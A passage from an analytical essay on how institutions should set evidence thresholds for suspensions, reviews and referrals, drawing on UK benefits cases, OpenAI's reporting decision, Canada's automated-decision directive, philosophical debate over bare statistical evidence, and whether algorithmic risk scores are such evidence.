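By the formula, suspending payments in the full scheme, where people had a 39 per cent chance of being ineligible, made sense only if wrongly suspending a family was less than about 0.64 times as bad as paying an ineligible one while HMRC checked. In the pilot, where the chance was 61 per cent, suspension made sense even if a wrongful one was up to about one and a half times as bad. HMRC never worked out how the two harms compared, and an internal audit found no formal assessment of the risks.

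Writing to everyone first and waiting a month would have spared most of the 14,400 eligible families a suspension and, by a rough calculation, given up less than 3 per cent of the savings from the exercise. HMRC puts those savings at about £60 million. The average family on Child Benefit has 1.7 children and, at 2026–27 rates, gets about £39.50 a week, or £171 a month. Paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would therefore have cost about £1.6 million, some of it recoverable.

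The best defence of HMRC is that an eligible family got its £171 back, while the state might never have recovered the same sum from someone abroad. A late payment is a nuisance for a comfortable household, but HMRC couldn't tell which households were comfortable, and claimants told reporters about financial trouble and distress after the sudden loss of income. Stopping a poor family's money for a month is very likely at least two-thirds as bad as the state losing £171.

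HMRC could have checked its own payroll records before deciding whether to suspend payments, with little burden on itself and none on the claimant. Failing to do so was a bigger mistake than its choice of threshold. When it ran a simplified payroll check in the autumn, it reinstated 5,327 payments, or 22 per cent of the total. About half of the remaining claimants were ineligible. Freiesleben and colleagues list "neglected overruling evidence" and incorrect data about a person among the grounds on which an institution should, by its own standards, reverse a decision. In HMRC's case, the payroll records were the neglected evidence and the cancelled trips were the incorrect data.

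A single threshold can work very badly for a particular group, as it did in Northern Ireland. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there and found 744 of the claimants eligible, so only 10 per cent of those flags were correct. A senior official told MPs that the pilot had probably covered about 140 Northern Irish cases, which may have been too few to reveal the problem.

Staff made the value judgement when they dropped the payroll check at a workshop in May 2025. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme. HMRC told the watchdog that staff had felt empowered to decide such things at a working level, and they appear to have treated the change as a matter of staffing. The change meant that HMRC accepted many more wrongful suspensions, though nobody had argued that this was acceptable.

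#### How quickly did HMRC correct its mistakes?

HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of October 2025 and fixed much of the process within two to four weeks of seeing the problems. But it couldn't tell the watchdog how long it took on average to reinstate a payment, so nobody can calculate *r* exactly for the scheme, though the corrected figures allow a rough estimate. By the end of December, HMRC had confirmed 12,800 of the 14,400 claimants it eventually found eligible. The other 1,600, or 11 per cent, had gone at least two months without a decision in their favour. If lasting harm sets in after two months, *r* was about 0.89. It must have been far lower for families who can't manage two weeks without the payment.

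Errors can also become less likely to be corrected as their number grows. HMRC handled 132 calls about the scheme in the week of 15 September and 3,205 in the week of 27 October. When false positives surge, more people call the same phone line, so a correction rate measured in a small pilot may not hold in a large rollout. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It regards that low figure as a good sign, but claimants had to show financial loss or distress to qualify, and some who had just struggled through 70 questions may not have wanted to fill in anything else.

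### Checking first makes suspension better founded

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, this time giving claimants a month to reply before suspending payments. Those whose payments are suspended get another month before a final decision. HMRC also brought back the payroll check, added ferry and rail records, and cut the number of documents it asks for. In almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July, the claimant was ineligible.

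Asking first delays the suspension, but it also provides evidence, whether or not the person replies. Suppose HMRC flags 1,000 people, half of them ineligible. If 90 per cent of the eligible people reply within the month with good evidence, 50 stay silent. If 80 per cent of the ineligible people also stay silent, that adds 400. HMRC would then suspend 450 people, of whom 89 per cent would be ineligible, compared with 50 per cent of those it flagged. These response rates are invented, but the method helps as long as eligible people are more likely than ineligible people to reply with good evidence.

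However, the 50 eligible people who stay silent aren't a random sample. They are more likely to be ill, to have moved house within Britain or to struggle with official English, and the same difficulties will make it harder for them to get their payments back. Checking first leaves far fewer errors, but those that remain probably have a lower *r*, so HMRC would be sensible to phone people before treating their silence as evidence. It made follow-up calls and sent texts during the cautious first months of the relaunch.

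The UK's Department for Work and Pensions used to suspend Universal Credit payments automatically when its software flagged them as suspicious. In January 2024, an official told MPs that the department had stopped doing this after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, according to Big Issue.

### Is an investigation harmless?

DWP's advances model comes close to supporting the view that, if suspension is the dangerous step, an agency can choose people for investigation on almost any evidence. According to DWP's fairness assessment, the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, or about £570 each. Applicants whose requests are flagged by the model and then approved by staff wait a median of one extra day. If we value an honest applicant's lost day at £20, the threshold for a human check is only about 3 per cent. That seems fine for the typical applicant,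 but half of these applicants wait at least an extra day, and people ask for advances because they are short of money.

Targeted Case Reviews, for which DWP began testing a new selection model in 2026, are much more demanding. Claimants must prove their entitlement within 14 days, often with documents from years earlier, or risk losing the benefit, according to *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, a Polish-language news report by Polish Express. Polish Express also reports that the programme re-examines more than a million Universal Credit awards a year and that claimants often don't understand why. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and concluded that the procedures raise significant questions about fair process. The sample is too small to establish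 how common any problem is, but the interviews are enough reason to doubt that a review only involves an employee looking at a file.

*Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) reports that DWP found 20 per cent of the claims it reviewed in 2024–25 to be incorrect, or about four needless reviews for each error found. By the formula, that is acceptable on average if a needless review is less than a quarter as bad as a missed error. The errors are costly, since the review programme saved an estimated £581 million between 2022–23 and 2024–25. A needless review may well meet that condition for a claimant with tidy records, but not for someone who is seriously ill and has to find five years of bank statements.

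A good model could reduce the number of needless reviews, and critics of the trial should take that seriously. If 20 per cent of reviews find an error, finding 200 errors takes 1,000 reviews, 800 of them needless. At 40 per cent, it takes 500 reviews, 300 of them needless. Whether claimants benefit depends on whether DWP then carries out fewer reviews or carries out just as many and finds more errors.

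Random selection spreads the burden of checks, but a model that associates complicated claims with errors will tend to pick the same people repeatedly, and disabled people often have complicated claims. The Administrative Fairness Lab wants DWP to review nobody more than once a year. It also warned that the department's earlier tools had disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants, IBTimes UK reported. DWP's own assessment of the advances model found that it was more likely to flag people in some age groups, even though those flags were less likely to be right. Using one threshold for everyone therefore led to more needless checks on those groups. The department planned to retrain the model.

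DWP points out that its staff will make every decision about the claims selected for review. This protects people from losing money because of a score alone, but not from the review itself, because the model strongly influences who is selected. Selecting a claim for review requires much less evidence than suspending it, but the agency still has to take into account what it requires people to do and what happens if they miss the deadline.

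### When the irreversible harm comes from waiting

In benefits cases, the agency can usually wait because the worst result is lost money. Waiting can do much more harm when a flag concerns violence. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for violent content in June 2025 and banned it. Employees considered telling the Canadian police, but the company decided the account didn't meet its standard for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. After the attack, OpenAI loosened its criteria and said it would now refer the same account.

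The evidence from June hadn't changed, so the new answer came from a new threshold. Whether the old threshold was wrong depends on how bad each kind of error is. If failing to report a future killer is 1,000 times as bad as reporting a harmless user, the formula puts the threshold at about 0.1 per cent. Even a threshold that low might not justify reporting everyone OpenAI flags for violence, because people write about killing for many reasons, including fiction and despair, and almost none of them go on to kill. If one flagged user in 10,000 did, the average risk would be 0.01 per cent, too low to justify reporting them all.

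The ratio of 1,000 also overstates the case for reporting, because a report does good only if the police can act on it. If a report would prevent one attack in five, the benefit is only 200 times the harm, and the threshold rises to about 0.5 per cent. The harm isn't trivial either, since armed police may visit a frightened teenager, and other users may stop confiding in a chatbot, or anyone else, if they expect to be reported.

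One terrible outcome isn't enough to judge OpenAI's decision or to set a reporting threshold. We would also need to know how many accounts looked equally alarming and came to nothing, and what the police would have done with the report. Still, the requirement of *imminent* danger looks questionable. It makes sense if the company can keep watching, gather better evidence and report later. A ban makes that harder, because the company will usually learn less about someone it has shut out. If nobody looks at the case again, a decision not to report is final, even if everyone involved thinks of it as a decision to wait.

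An institution may also have options between a ban and a police referral, such as a second review by someone trained in assessing threats. When both possible mistakes are grave, such a step is valuable because it improves the estimate of *p* before anyone has to decide whether to refer the case.

### When "reversible" is only a label

Canada's federal government has written reversibility into its rules for automated decisions. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which it amended in June 2025, a department must complete an impact assessment before it uses a system to make or support decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire whose topics include how long the effects will last and whether the department can reverse them. The total score places the system in one of four levels.

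| Level | Expected impact | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A human |

Other safeguards increase with the level. Expert peer review starts at Level II, for example, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

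The structure is sensible and, like the formula, requires more protection as *r* falls, but it doesn't set a probability threshold. A department could put an inaccurate system in Level I and let it decide cases alone, although the department would still have to meet the directive's requirements on testing and data quality.

A bigger weakness is that departments answer the questions in advance, from their own point of view. HMRC's equality assessment predicted that eligible families would face a "small additional administrational burden". If HMRC had filled in the Canadian questionnaire the same way, it would presumably have described the suspensions as reversible, since it could always pay the money back. Level II would then have allowed a system to suspend people without human involvement. But HMRC staff decided on every suspension, so Canada's Level III requirement for human involvement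 wouldn't have prevented the problem by itself.

Refunding money reverses the transaction, but it doesn't necessarily reverse what happened in the meantime. Michigan could cancel a false fraud debt more easily than it could undo the bankruptcy it caused. Release from jail may not undo the effects of an arrest either. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, lost her home while in jail over a false face match. Institutions that call a measure reversible usually mean that they have the power to withdraw it, but the formula depends on how often they actually do so before the lasting harm begins.

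The institution can find this out by following the people it wrongly acted against and recording how many days each waited for a correction. It then has to compare those waits with a deadline that matters to the claimants, such as the date rent is due, rather than with its own target for closing cases. It should not assume an *r* of 0.9 until it has made that comparison. It should also look for errors among people who never complained, because a system that corrects mistakes only on request will count a case as a success when the person gives up.

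It can also improve *r*. A suspension could lapse automatically after three weeks unless an official renews it with reasons, so that delay would work against the agency instead of the claimant. An emergency payment could cover rent during the enquiry. Either measure would reduce the harm of a wrongful suspension, so the agency could justifiably act on somewhat weaker evidence. Even an agency that cares only about fraud therefore has a reason to be quick.

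Suppose the woman with the new bank account has no savings, her rent is due in ten days, and the agency usually takes six weeks to lift a mistaken suspension. Her landlord may have started eviction proceedings by then. The agency will record the suspension as temporary, but her chance of a timely correction is close to zero. With the harms assumed in the first table, the agency would need to be about 90 per cent sure before suspending her, the same level of certainty it would need to end her payments permanently.

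## Can a high probability alone justify punishing someone?

Under the threshold formula, an institution that is 99 per cent sure of someone's guilt may punish them if a wrongful punishment is less than 99 times as bad as letting a guilty person go. Applied to trials, the formula is a version of legal probabilism, the view that proving a claim in law means showing that its probability exceeds a threshold. The best-known objection rests on a few invented cases in which the probability is high enough but a verdict against the defendant still seems wrong. Philosophers call this the proof paradox.

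In one thought experiment, a hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill the guard while the other stands aside. Security footage shows how many took part but is too poor to identify anyone, and there is no other evidence. Prosecutors pick one of the hundred at random and put him on trial. He is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet most people would not convict him. According to Krauss's *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, the legal scholar Charles Nesson's original 1979 version had only 25 prisoners, 24 of them killers. Later writers raised the probability of guilt, but people were still reluctant to convict.

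The same problem arises in civil cases, where a claimant need only show that their claim is more likely true than not. In L. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 example, the organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid. No tickets were issued, so no spectator can prove that he paid. A spectator picked at random is 50.1 per cent likely to have got in without paying, so the organisers should apparently win a lawsuit against him. By the same reasoning, they should win against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid.

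In the blue bus case, a bus injures a pedestrian whose only evidence against the Blue Bus Company is that it runs 80 per cent of the buses in town. The case resembles a real lawsuit from 1945. The claimant, Mrs Smith, had evidence that a negligently driven bus had harmed her on Main Street and that the defendant held the only franchise for a bus line there (Thomson 1986, *Liability and Individualized Evidence*). The trial court did not let the jury decide the case, and Massachusetts's highest court upheld that ruling (Adams 2023, *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*). Adams also cites experiments in which large majorities of mock jurors refused to hold a bus company liable on such figures.

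Suppose that instead of the prison footage, there is a nurse who testifies that she was at a window and saw this prisoner join the attack. When she identifies someone in such conditions, she is right 95 per cent of the time. Most people would convict on her word. But if courts convicted 100 defendants, each on the word of a witness like her, about five would be innocent, compared with about one if the evidence were as strong as the footage. Anyone who would convict on her testimony but not on the footage therefore needs a reason to prefer evidence that produces more wrongful convictions.

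The footage is bare statistical evidence because it places the defendant in a group whose members are mostly guilty but doesn't distinguish him from the rest. The nurse's testimony is individualised because it is about him. Philosophers disagree about why this difference should matter.

### If he had stood aside

On Thomson's account, evidence is individualised only if it has an appropriate causal link with the fact it is meant to prove. Usually the crime causes the evidence, as when a burglar leaves fingerprints. The evidence can also be a cause of the crime, such as a gambling debt that drives someone to steal, or another effect of the same cause, such as an earlier outburst by a man whose rage later led him to attack a stranger. If the nurse is right, the prisoner's attack caused her testimony. But what the court can make out in the footage would be the same whether he was one of the 99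 or the man who stood aside.

Gardiner points out in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence* that this requirement is too strict. If the prisoner is innocent, there is no guilt to cause the evidence, so there can be no individualised evidence against him, however convincing the witness. Yet courts sometimes convict an innocent person on good evidence without being at fault. Thomson says that jurors need only be sure beyond reasonable doubt that they have facts guaranteeing guilt. But jurors who rely on the nurse are only 95 per cent sure that the attack caused her testimony, and it is still unclear why that should be better than being 99 per cent sure of guilt.

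David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in 2012. A belief is *sensitive* if the person who holds it would probably not have held it if it had been false. If the prisoner had stood aside, the nurse would probably not have said that she saw him attack. The footage would still have shown 98 or 99 attackers, so a court that relied on that proportion would have convicted him anyway.

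Honest mistakes are also a problem for the sensitivity standard. A court that convicts an innocent man believes something false, and a false belief can't be sensitive, so no wrongful conviction could meet the standard, even after a faultless trial. Ross notes that defenders can apply the standard to methods instead, requiring courts to use kinds of evidence that tend to produce sensitive beliefs. They then have to say how strong the tendency must be and what counts as a single method.

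Enoch, Spectre and Fisher are concerned with incentives and don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. If the footage were enough to convict, a prisoner who saw the attack starting could not reduce his chance of punishment by staying out of it. This argument suits the yard, which he can't leave, but few other cases. A would-be gatecrasher can avoid liability by staying at home. Most thefts and assaults would not happen at all if the culprit held back, so there would be nothing to prosecute. Enoch and Fisher accept that courts should admit statistical evidence for offences of that kind, such as spousal abuse, and Gardiner replies that most offences are of that kind. The incentive argument also gives the wrong sort of reason against convicting, because convicting the man who stood aside seems to wrong him, whatever its effect on other people's behaviour.

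Duncan Pritchard's condition is *safety*. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in every possible situation that closely resembles the actual one. The belief that a lottery ticket will lose is unsafe, because only a few balls have to fall differently for it to win. The belief that this prisoner attacked is unsafe too, because he could easily have been the one who stood aside. A false belief is never safe, since the actual situation counts as one of the close ones, so the condition also rules out every honest mistake. Krauss objects on more practical grounds that people who face a risk of wrongful conviction presumably care how probable it is. It's hard to see why they would accept a higher probability of error in exchange for the error requiring a situation less like the actual one.

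### If the court turned out to be wrong

In Martin Smith's account, evidence gives a claim *normic support* if it would be less normal, in the sense of needing more explanation, for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. If the nurse turned out to be wrong, there would have to be an explanation, such as a lie, poor light or a lookalike. Convicting the wrong man on the footage would need no such explanation, because someone had to be the one who stood aside. Smith's account still allows for honest mistakes, since an innocent man can face evidence that normically supports his guilt, provided that something abnormal lies behind it.

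Enoch and colleagues ask why the law should care whether an error would need explanation, since an error that needs none does the defendant no more harm. Gardiner thinks a court wrongs an innocent man if its only answer to him is "you win some you lose some". That captures much of what seems wrong in the prison case. But normalcy is hard to define. Ross observes that a psychologist who knows how often witnesses err under stress might not think such an error needed special explanation, so the normic support that testimony provides could shrink as science advances. Smith also concedes that a normic standard would block convictions based on a DNA match alone, which courts tend to allow.

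Sarah Moss argues that a court needs knowledge, not just a high probability, to convict someone. The holder of one ticket in a huge lottery can be almost certain that it will lose but, many philosophers think, doesn't know that until the draw. In the same way, the court in the prison case doesn't know that the prisoner attacked. Moss extends the requirement to civil cases by allowing knowledge of probabilities. The court must know that the defendant is *probably* liable, which can be true even if he isn't. For a conviction, it must know that guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. In the prison case it seems to know that guilt is 99 per cent probable, so Moss has to explain why the remaining 1 per cent is a reasonable doubt. Krauss objects that Moss gives no good reason to think defendants have a right to be convicted only on knowledge. Model jury instructions for civil cases in several US federal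 circuits do not mention a knowledge requirement.

Gardiner later proposed that the evidence must rule out the *relevant alternatives*, the relevant ways in which the claim could be false, which need not be the most probable ones. In Gardiner's version for civil cases, quoted in Pardo's *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof* (2025), these include the errors that "a judge would most expect to see". In the yard case, the obvious alternative is that the defendant is the man who stood aside, and the footage does nothing to rule that out. The nurse's testimony rules it out unless she is lying or mistaken, and the defence can question her about that.

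Pardo objects that this demands too much of civil claimants, who in the United States need only offer a better explanation than the other side's, without eliminating every alternative that a thoughtful judge might consider. The objection has little force in the prison case, where the defence would raise the alternative at once. It is harder to explain what makes an alternative relevant. A probabilist will reply that a 1 per cent chance is too small to matter, and Gardiner needs a reason to disagree other than the intuition about the prisoners.

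Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, tries to solve the paradox using probability itself. Günther holds that a court should convict if and only if it can rationally believe in guilt. Following a theory by Hannes Leitgeb, Günther says that rational belief needs a probability that is not only high but stable. In the simplest case, a claim *A* is stable if

P(*A* | *B*) > 1/2 for every *B* that is compatible with *A* and has a probability above zero.

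Guilt must be stable, meaning that it must remain more likely than not whatever the court learns, as long as the new information leaves guilt possible. Suppose the court learned that the man who stood aside was either the defendant or prisoner number 2. The probability of the defendant's guilt would fall from 99 to 50 per cent, so his guilt isn't stable. In the nurse's case, the only possibilities are that she is right or that she is wrong. Only learning that she is right would leave guilt possible, so the probability of guilt can't fall below 95 per cent.

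The result depends on how finely the court divides the possibilities. Julia Staffel objected that irrelevant details can destroy stability, and her objection applies to the nurse's testimony. Suppose the court also considers how an unrelated 20-sided die landed. If it learned that *either the prisoner is innocent or the die landed on 1*, the probability of guilt would fall to 0.0475 / (0.05 + 0.0475), or about 49 per cent. Günther answers that a sensible court ignores irrelevant possibilities. But a court can also divide the possibilities too coarsely. If it considers only whether this prisoner attacked, the footage makes guilt 99 per cent probable, and guilt is stable. Günther would reply, correctly, that the footage bears equally on all hundred men while the nurse's testimony concerns only one, but the theory was supposed to explain that difference.

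Lara Buchak argues that you should blame someone if and only if you believe, or know, that they did wrong. Being 99 per cent confident isn't enough, because confidence and belief respond to different kinds of evidence, and statistics often produce high confidence without belief. Jurors who convict take a stand on whether the prisoner did it, so they need to believe the prisoner did, and the footage doesn't justify that belief. Krauss suggests that very high confidence might justify blame, and doubts that a trial assigns blame in the way people blame each other. Adams notes that people resist using bare statistics in court even when they judge the evidence good enough to believe the defendant guilty, so a lack of belief can't fully explain their resistance.

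### The case for going by the odds

Few philosophers defend legal probabilism outright, but its defenders have good arguments. One is that all evidence rests on generalisations. The nurse is credible because witnesses like her, in conditions like those, are usually right. Her testimony therefore also puts the defendant in a group, the people such witnesses have identified, of whom 5 per cent are innocent. Cross-examination might reveal some mistakes, but if the 95 per cent figure already accounts for it, nothing is left to tell the innocent ones apart. Krauss quotes the American judge Richard Posner: "All evidence is probabilistic—statistical evidence merely explicitly so."

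Courts also accept DNA evidence, which experts present as a statistic. In a "cold hit", the police find a suspect by searching a database and may have almost no other evidence against him. As with a face search, a match that one unrelated person in ten million would share is weaker evidence than it sounds. But some DNA profiles are far rarer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Missouri appeal court held in 2008 that a match could be enough to convict if the chance of another source was one in a quintillion (a billion billion) and casual contact couldn't explain the sample.

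DNA evidence is a serious problem for Smith, but less so for Thomson or for Enoch and colleagues. A man who leaves blood on a knife causes the match, and if he hadn't left it, the sample would almost certainly not have matched him. Enoch and Fisher say that jurors who rely on DNA infer the best explanation of the match, whereas jurors in the prisoners case infer guilt from membership of a group.

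Ross makes the distinction harder to maintain by adding statistics together. Suppose the Blue company runs 75 per cent of the buses on a route and the Red company the rest. Tyre marks at the scene match a brand on 90 per cent of Blue's buses and 5 per cent of Red's. A hubcap found in the road matches 96 per cent of Blue's and 2 per cent of Red's. If tyres and hubcaps vary independently within each company, the odds that the bus was Blue's are

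(75/25) × (90/5) × (96/2) = 2,592 to 1.

All the evidence is still statistical, but it no longer seems unfair to hold Blue responsible.

In civil law, courts already rely on statistics when claimants can't get better evidence. In 1980, Californian judges allowed a woman harmed by a drug to recover from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell whose pills had caused the harm. When workers fell ill after breathing asbestos under several negligent employers, British courts held employers liable although no one could show whose fibres had caused the disease. Ross defends this by arguing that the employers were equally at fault and only luck decided which of them did the damage. That argument doesn't justify convicting the prisoners, because the man who stood aside did nothing wrong.

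Proportional liability might solve the rodeo case. Krauss suggests letting the organisers collect about half the admission price from everyone, so that they recover no more than they are owed. In the yard case, the same scheme would give each of the hundred men 99 per cent of a murder sentence, although one of them is certainly innocent.

Probabilists also point out that people are harmed when courts refuse good evidence. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher ask anyone who would give up accuracy for the sake of knowledge "How many more people are you willing to have assaulted, or murdered, or raped". If nobody can be convicted on the footage, 99 killers escape punishment to spare one innocent man, far more than Blackstone's ratio of ten to one. Relying on witnesses like the nurse would also almost guarantee a wrongful conviction over enough cases. If courts convicted 100 people on such testimony, and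 the witnesses' errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful conviction would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent, compared with certainty if all hundred were convicted on the footage.

Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan, who defend legal probabilism, respond to the worry that courts would apply a number mechanically. They argue that the threshold can vary with the stakes, so a judge would still have to consider the circumstances. They and others also argue that intuitions about such artificial cases may not carry over to realistic ones. This is a fair caution about the prisoners example, since real investigators would normally find blood, injuries or someone willing to talk. But it doesn't show that the intuition is mistaken in the example itself, which stipulates that they find nothing.

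Pardo thinks there is no paradox, because it arises only if the proportion of buses measures the strength of the evidence and the standard of proof is a probability, and Pardo denies both. In Pardo's view, courts compare explanations, and the invented cases contain too little detail for a court to decide them. Pardo also points out that American case law draws no general distinction between statistical and other evidence. But a court that heard the prison case would have to decide it, and "he was one of the 99" looks like a much better explanation than "he was the one who wasn't", unless explanations are judged by something other than probability.

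### What to believe, whom to blame and what rule to adopt

Much of the dispute conflates what a court should believe, whom it may blame and what rule a legal system should adopt, though these questions can have different answers. On the evidence, everyone should believe that the prisoner very probably attacked the guard. Sensitivity, safety, normic support and stability are proposed tests of whether anyone may also believe outright that he did. But even a perfect theory of belief would not settle what courts should do. Krauss is right that many philosophers concentrate on showing that statistics don't give knowledge and say too little about why a verdict needs it.

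Ross tries to fill that gap for criminal law by arguing that a guilty verdict leads to moral blame and perhaps retributive punishment, so it should rest on evidence that can lead the community to believe the defendant is guilty. Adams appeals instead to a right to security. Because the state puts people at risk by trying them, it must guard against wrongly harming them across a range of circumstances, not just happen to get most cases right. Adams quotes the legal scholar Hock Lai Ho, who says that when a verdict against a defendant rests on statistics alone, "we gamble on the facts at his expense".

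The innocent prisoner did the right thing by standing aside in the yard, but this made no difference to the evidence against him. He can't dispute the footage at his trial, because he agrees that it is accurate. A man whom the nurse wrongly identified can at least challenge her eyesight, memory or honesty. He may fail, and prison will be just as bad for him, but the court that convicts him has evidence about what he did. The footage provides no such evidence about the man who stood aside. That seems a good reason not to blame any particular prisoner on the footage alone, even if he is 99 per cent likely to deserve it.

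A legal system also has to consider how many guilty people its rules would free. A rule against convicting on group statistics alone will free few if cases like the prisoners' are rare, but a rule against convicting on DNA alone would free many more people who are almost certainly guilty. There is also less reason for a rule against DNA, because a match usually depends on what the culprit left behind. Civil courts have more freedom to rely on statistics because they can compensate a victim without condemning anyone, and because refusing statistics may leave an injured person with nothing.

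Rules can also encourage claimants to look for better evidence. Some probabilists say that a court should lower its estimate when a claimant brings only a statistic, because it is suspicious that the claimant has nothing else. This explains the blue bus case well, since the woman might have obtained timetables or repair records. It doesn't explain the prison case, where nobody is hiding anything and no better evidence exists. Ross concludes that whether statistics are enough depends on the case and on what justice requires there. This conclusion fits the cases better than any of the theories does, though it is less tidy than a single theory.

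### Questioning the prisoners

The prison authorities may question all hundred men without believing that any particular one is guilty, so most of the conditions on belief don't apply. Buchak's rule doesn't apply either, because asking a man where he was standing doesn't blame him. The incentive argument is much weaker too, since a prisoner who expects questions either way still has good reason to stay out of the attack if only the guilty face punishment afterwards. Moss's account could allow questioning because the authorities know that each man may well be guilty. On Gardiner's account of relevant alternatives, they can leave open the possibility that he stood aside, because the questions are meant to find out whether he did.

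Lawyers who quantify the American standards for searches and arrests usually put reasonable suspicion at 10 to 50 per cent and probable cause at 30 to 60 per cent, according to Gardiner. If probability were all that mattered, statistics alone would often be enough to justify a search or an arrest. Gardiner imagines police who know that underage drinking is ubiquitous at student house parties and search every underage guest on arrival. These searches seem improper, even though the probability may be high. Searching a guest who was vomiting in the bushes would seem more acceptable.

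Normic support explains the difference, because it would be surprising if that guest hadn't been drinking. Gardiner also uses it to explain part of what is wrong with frisking people because of their demographic group. If suspicion requires normic support, an officer who frisks someone on that basis implies that people like them would *normally* be committing a crime, which insults the person or the group even if the statistics are correct. Thomson's causal account is harder to extend to these lower standards, because the police often have to act long before they have anything like a guarantee.

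Adams's argument is about trials, but it also seems to apply whenever the state puts someone's important interests at risk, and more strongly as the harm grows. Ten minutes of questioning puts very little at risk. If the authorities kept all hundred men in solitary confinement for months while they investigated, they would be punishing the man who stood aside, and calling it an investigation would not improve their evidence against him.

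## Are AI outputs merely statistical evidence?

A risk score looks a lot like the evidence against the prisoners. If the benefits agency's model is calibrated, about a tenth of the claimants with a score of 90 per cent are honest, and the score doesn't show whether the woman with the new bank account is one of them. If a court should not convict a prisoner on the proportion of killers in the yard, perhaps the agency should not penalise her because of her score, however accurate the model is.

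Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, extends this worry from punishment to loans, medical appointments and anything else that institutions allocate. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If an institution should give someone a benefit or burden because they have some property, that property is what merits it.
2. To allocate on merit, the institution must be justified in believing that this person has the property.
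3. Purely statistical evidence doesn't justify such a belief.
4. A model's score is purely statistical, because it only places the person in a group whose members have the property at a certain rate.
5. So an institution shouldn't allocate benefits or burdens on a score alone.

To defend the first step, Holm imagines a lender that gives loans to people with full-time jobs. It loses its records before paying out and has to use a model that predicts with 95 per cent accuracy who has a job. Its evidence is now statistical, but applicants still merit a loan because they have a job, not because they are likely to have one. The second step extends Lara Buchak's view that blame requires belief. How much you blame a thief depends on how bad the theft was, not on how sure you are that they did it, and Holm thinks allocation works the same way. For the third step, Holm relies on the accounts of sensitivity,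 safety and normic support, which all imply that something is wrong with group statistics but differ on what it is.

### A child and an eye patient

In one of Holm's test cases, a county uses a model to screen calls about child mistreatment. A call about a girl named Hannah scores 3 out of 10, meaning that three in ten children with similar records suffer mistreatment, and the county closes her case without a visit. In another, a clinic's software gives a diabetic patient, Harry, a score of 2 out of 10 for an eye disease that causes blindness if untreated. The clinic tells him to come back in a year instead of sending him to a specialist. On Holm's argument, neither institution is justified in believing that the person doesn't need help.

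The decision about Hannah looks wrong for a simpler reason. By the threshold formula, a 30 per cent chance of mistreatment justifies a visit if missing a mistreated child is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless visit, which it surely is. Holm assumes that the county sets its threshold to get as many classifications right as possible, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Harry's case is closer, because specialists are scarce and a needless appointment may delay someone else's. He should still see a specialist if missing the disease is more than four times as bad as a needless appointment.

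The second step also applies poorly to investigations. If the county could visit only the children it justifiably believed to be mistreated, it could hardly investigate, since it visits to find out whether a child is being mistreated. A serious *risk* of mistreatment is more plausibly what merits a visit, and a calibrated score is good evidence of that risk. Holm's argument is much stronger when the agency wants to penalise someone, because a person merits a penalty for fraud only if they committed it.

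An obvious objection is that accuracy should matter more than the type of evidence. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher say they would rather their children lived under a legal system that convicts fewer innocent people than one that convicts only on philosophically respectable evidence. Holm replies that an allocation expresses a judgement about what someone merits, so a legitimate allocation must rest on establishing the facts, not on estimating how likely they are. This nearly repeats the second step, and it would be little comfort to someone wrongly convicted by the less accurate system. But Holm also concedes that the argument gives only one reason against relying on scores, which other reasons can outweigh, and finds a ban on automated eye screening "hard to accept". Institutions that use such screening should explain openly why its benefits justify deciding on weaker grounds.

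### Judges generalise too

Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, compares two bail hearings. In the first, an algorithm weighs the accused's age, sex and alleged offence, and the judge follows its recommendation to detain him. In the second, the judge considers those facts along with his demeanour, criminal record, lack of a steady job and drug problem, and also detains him. The second judge also generalises, for example by assuming that people without steady jobs are more likely to flee. The main difference is that someone has tested the algorithm's generalisations. So the objection to algorithmic scores can't simply be that they draw on other people's behaviour.

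Bail also shows that some legal questions are about probability. The court has to decide whether the accused poses a high risk of fleeing, not whether he will flee, and statistics are directly relevant to that risk. The same is true of Hannah's visit.

Chiao also proposes judging whether a method tracks the truth by how well it separates the guilty from the innocent over many cases, as doctors judge a medical test. The sensitivity test, by contrast, applies to a single verdict. Suppose the police initially suspect all hundred prisoners in the yard, 99 of whom are killers, and all 9,900 people in the nearby town. If they use the rule "believe he is guilty if he was in the yard", they identify all 99 killers and accuse only one of the 9,901 innocent people. If they suspect only the hundred prisoners, the same rule leads them to accuse everyone, so it doesn't help them separate the guilty from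 the innocent.

This is a useful warning about vendors' figures, because a fraud model will look better if its test data include thousands of claims that no caseworker would have suspected. It does less to justify convicting a prisoner. However many townspeople the rule clears, it still doesn't distinguish the killers from the man who stood aside, and Chiao accepts that ruling out people who were never in question doesn't count in a method's favour.

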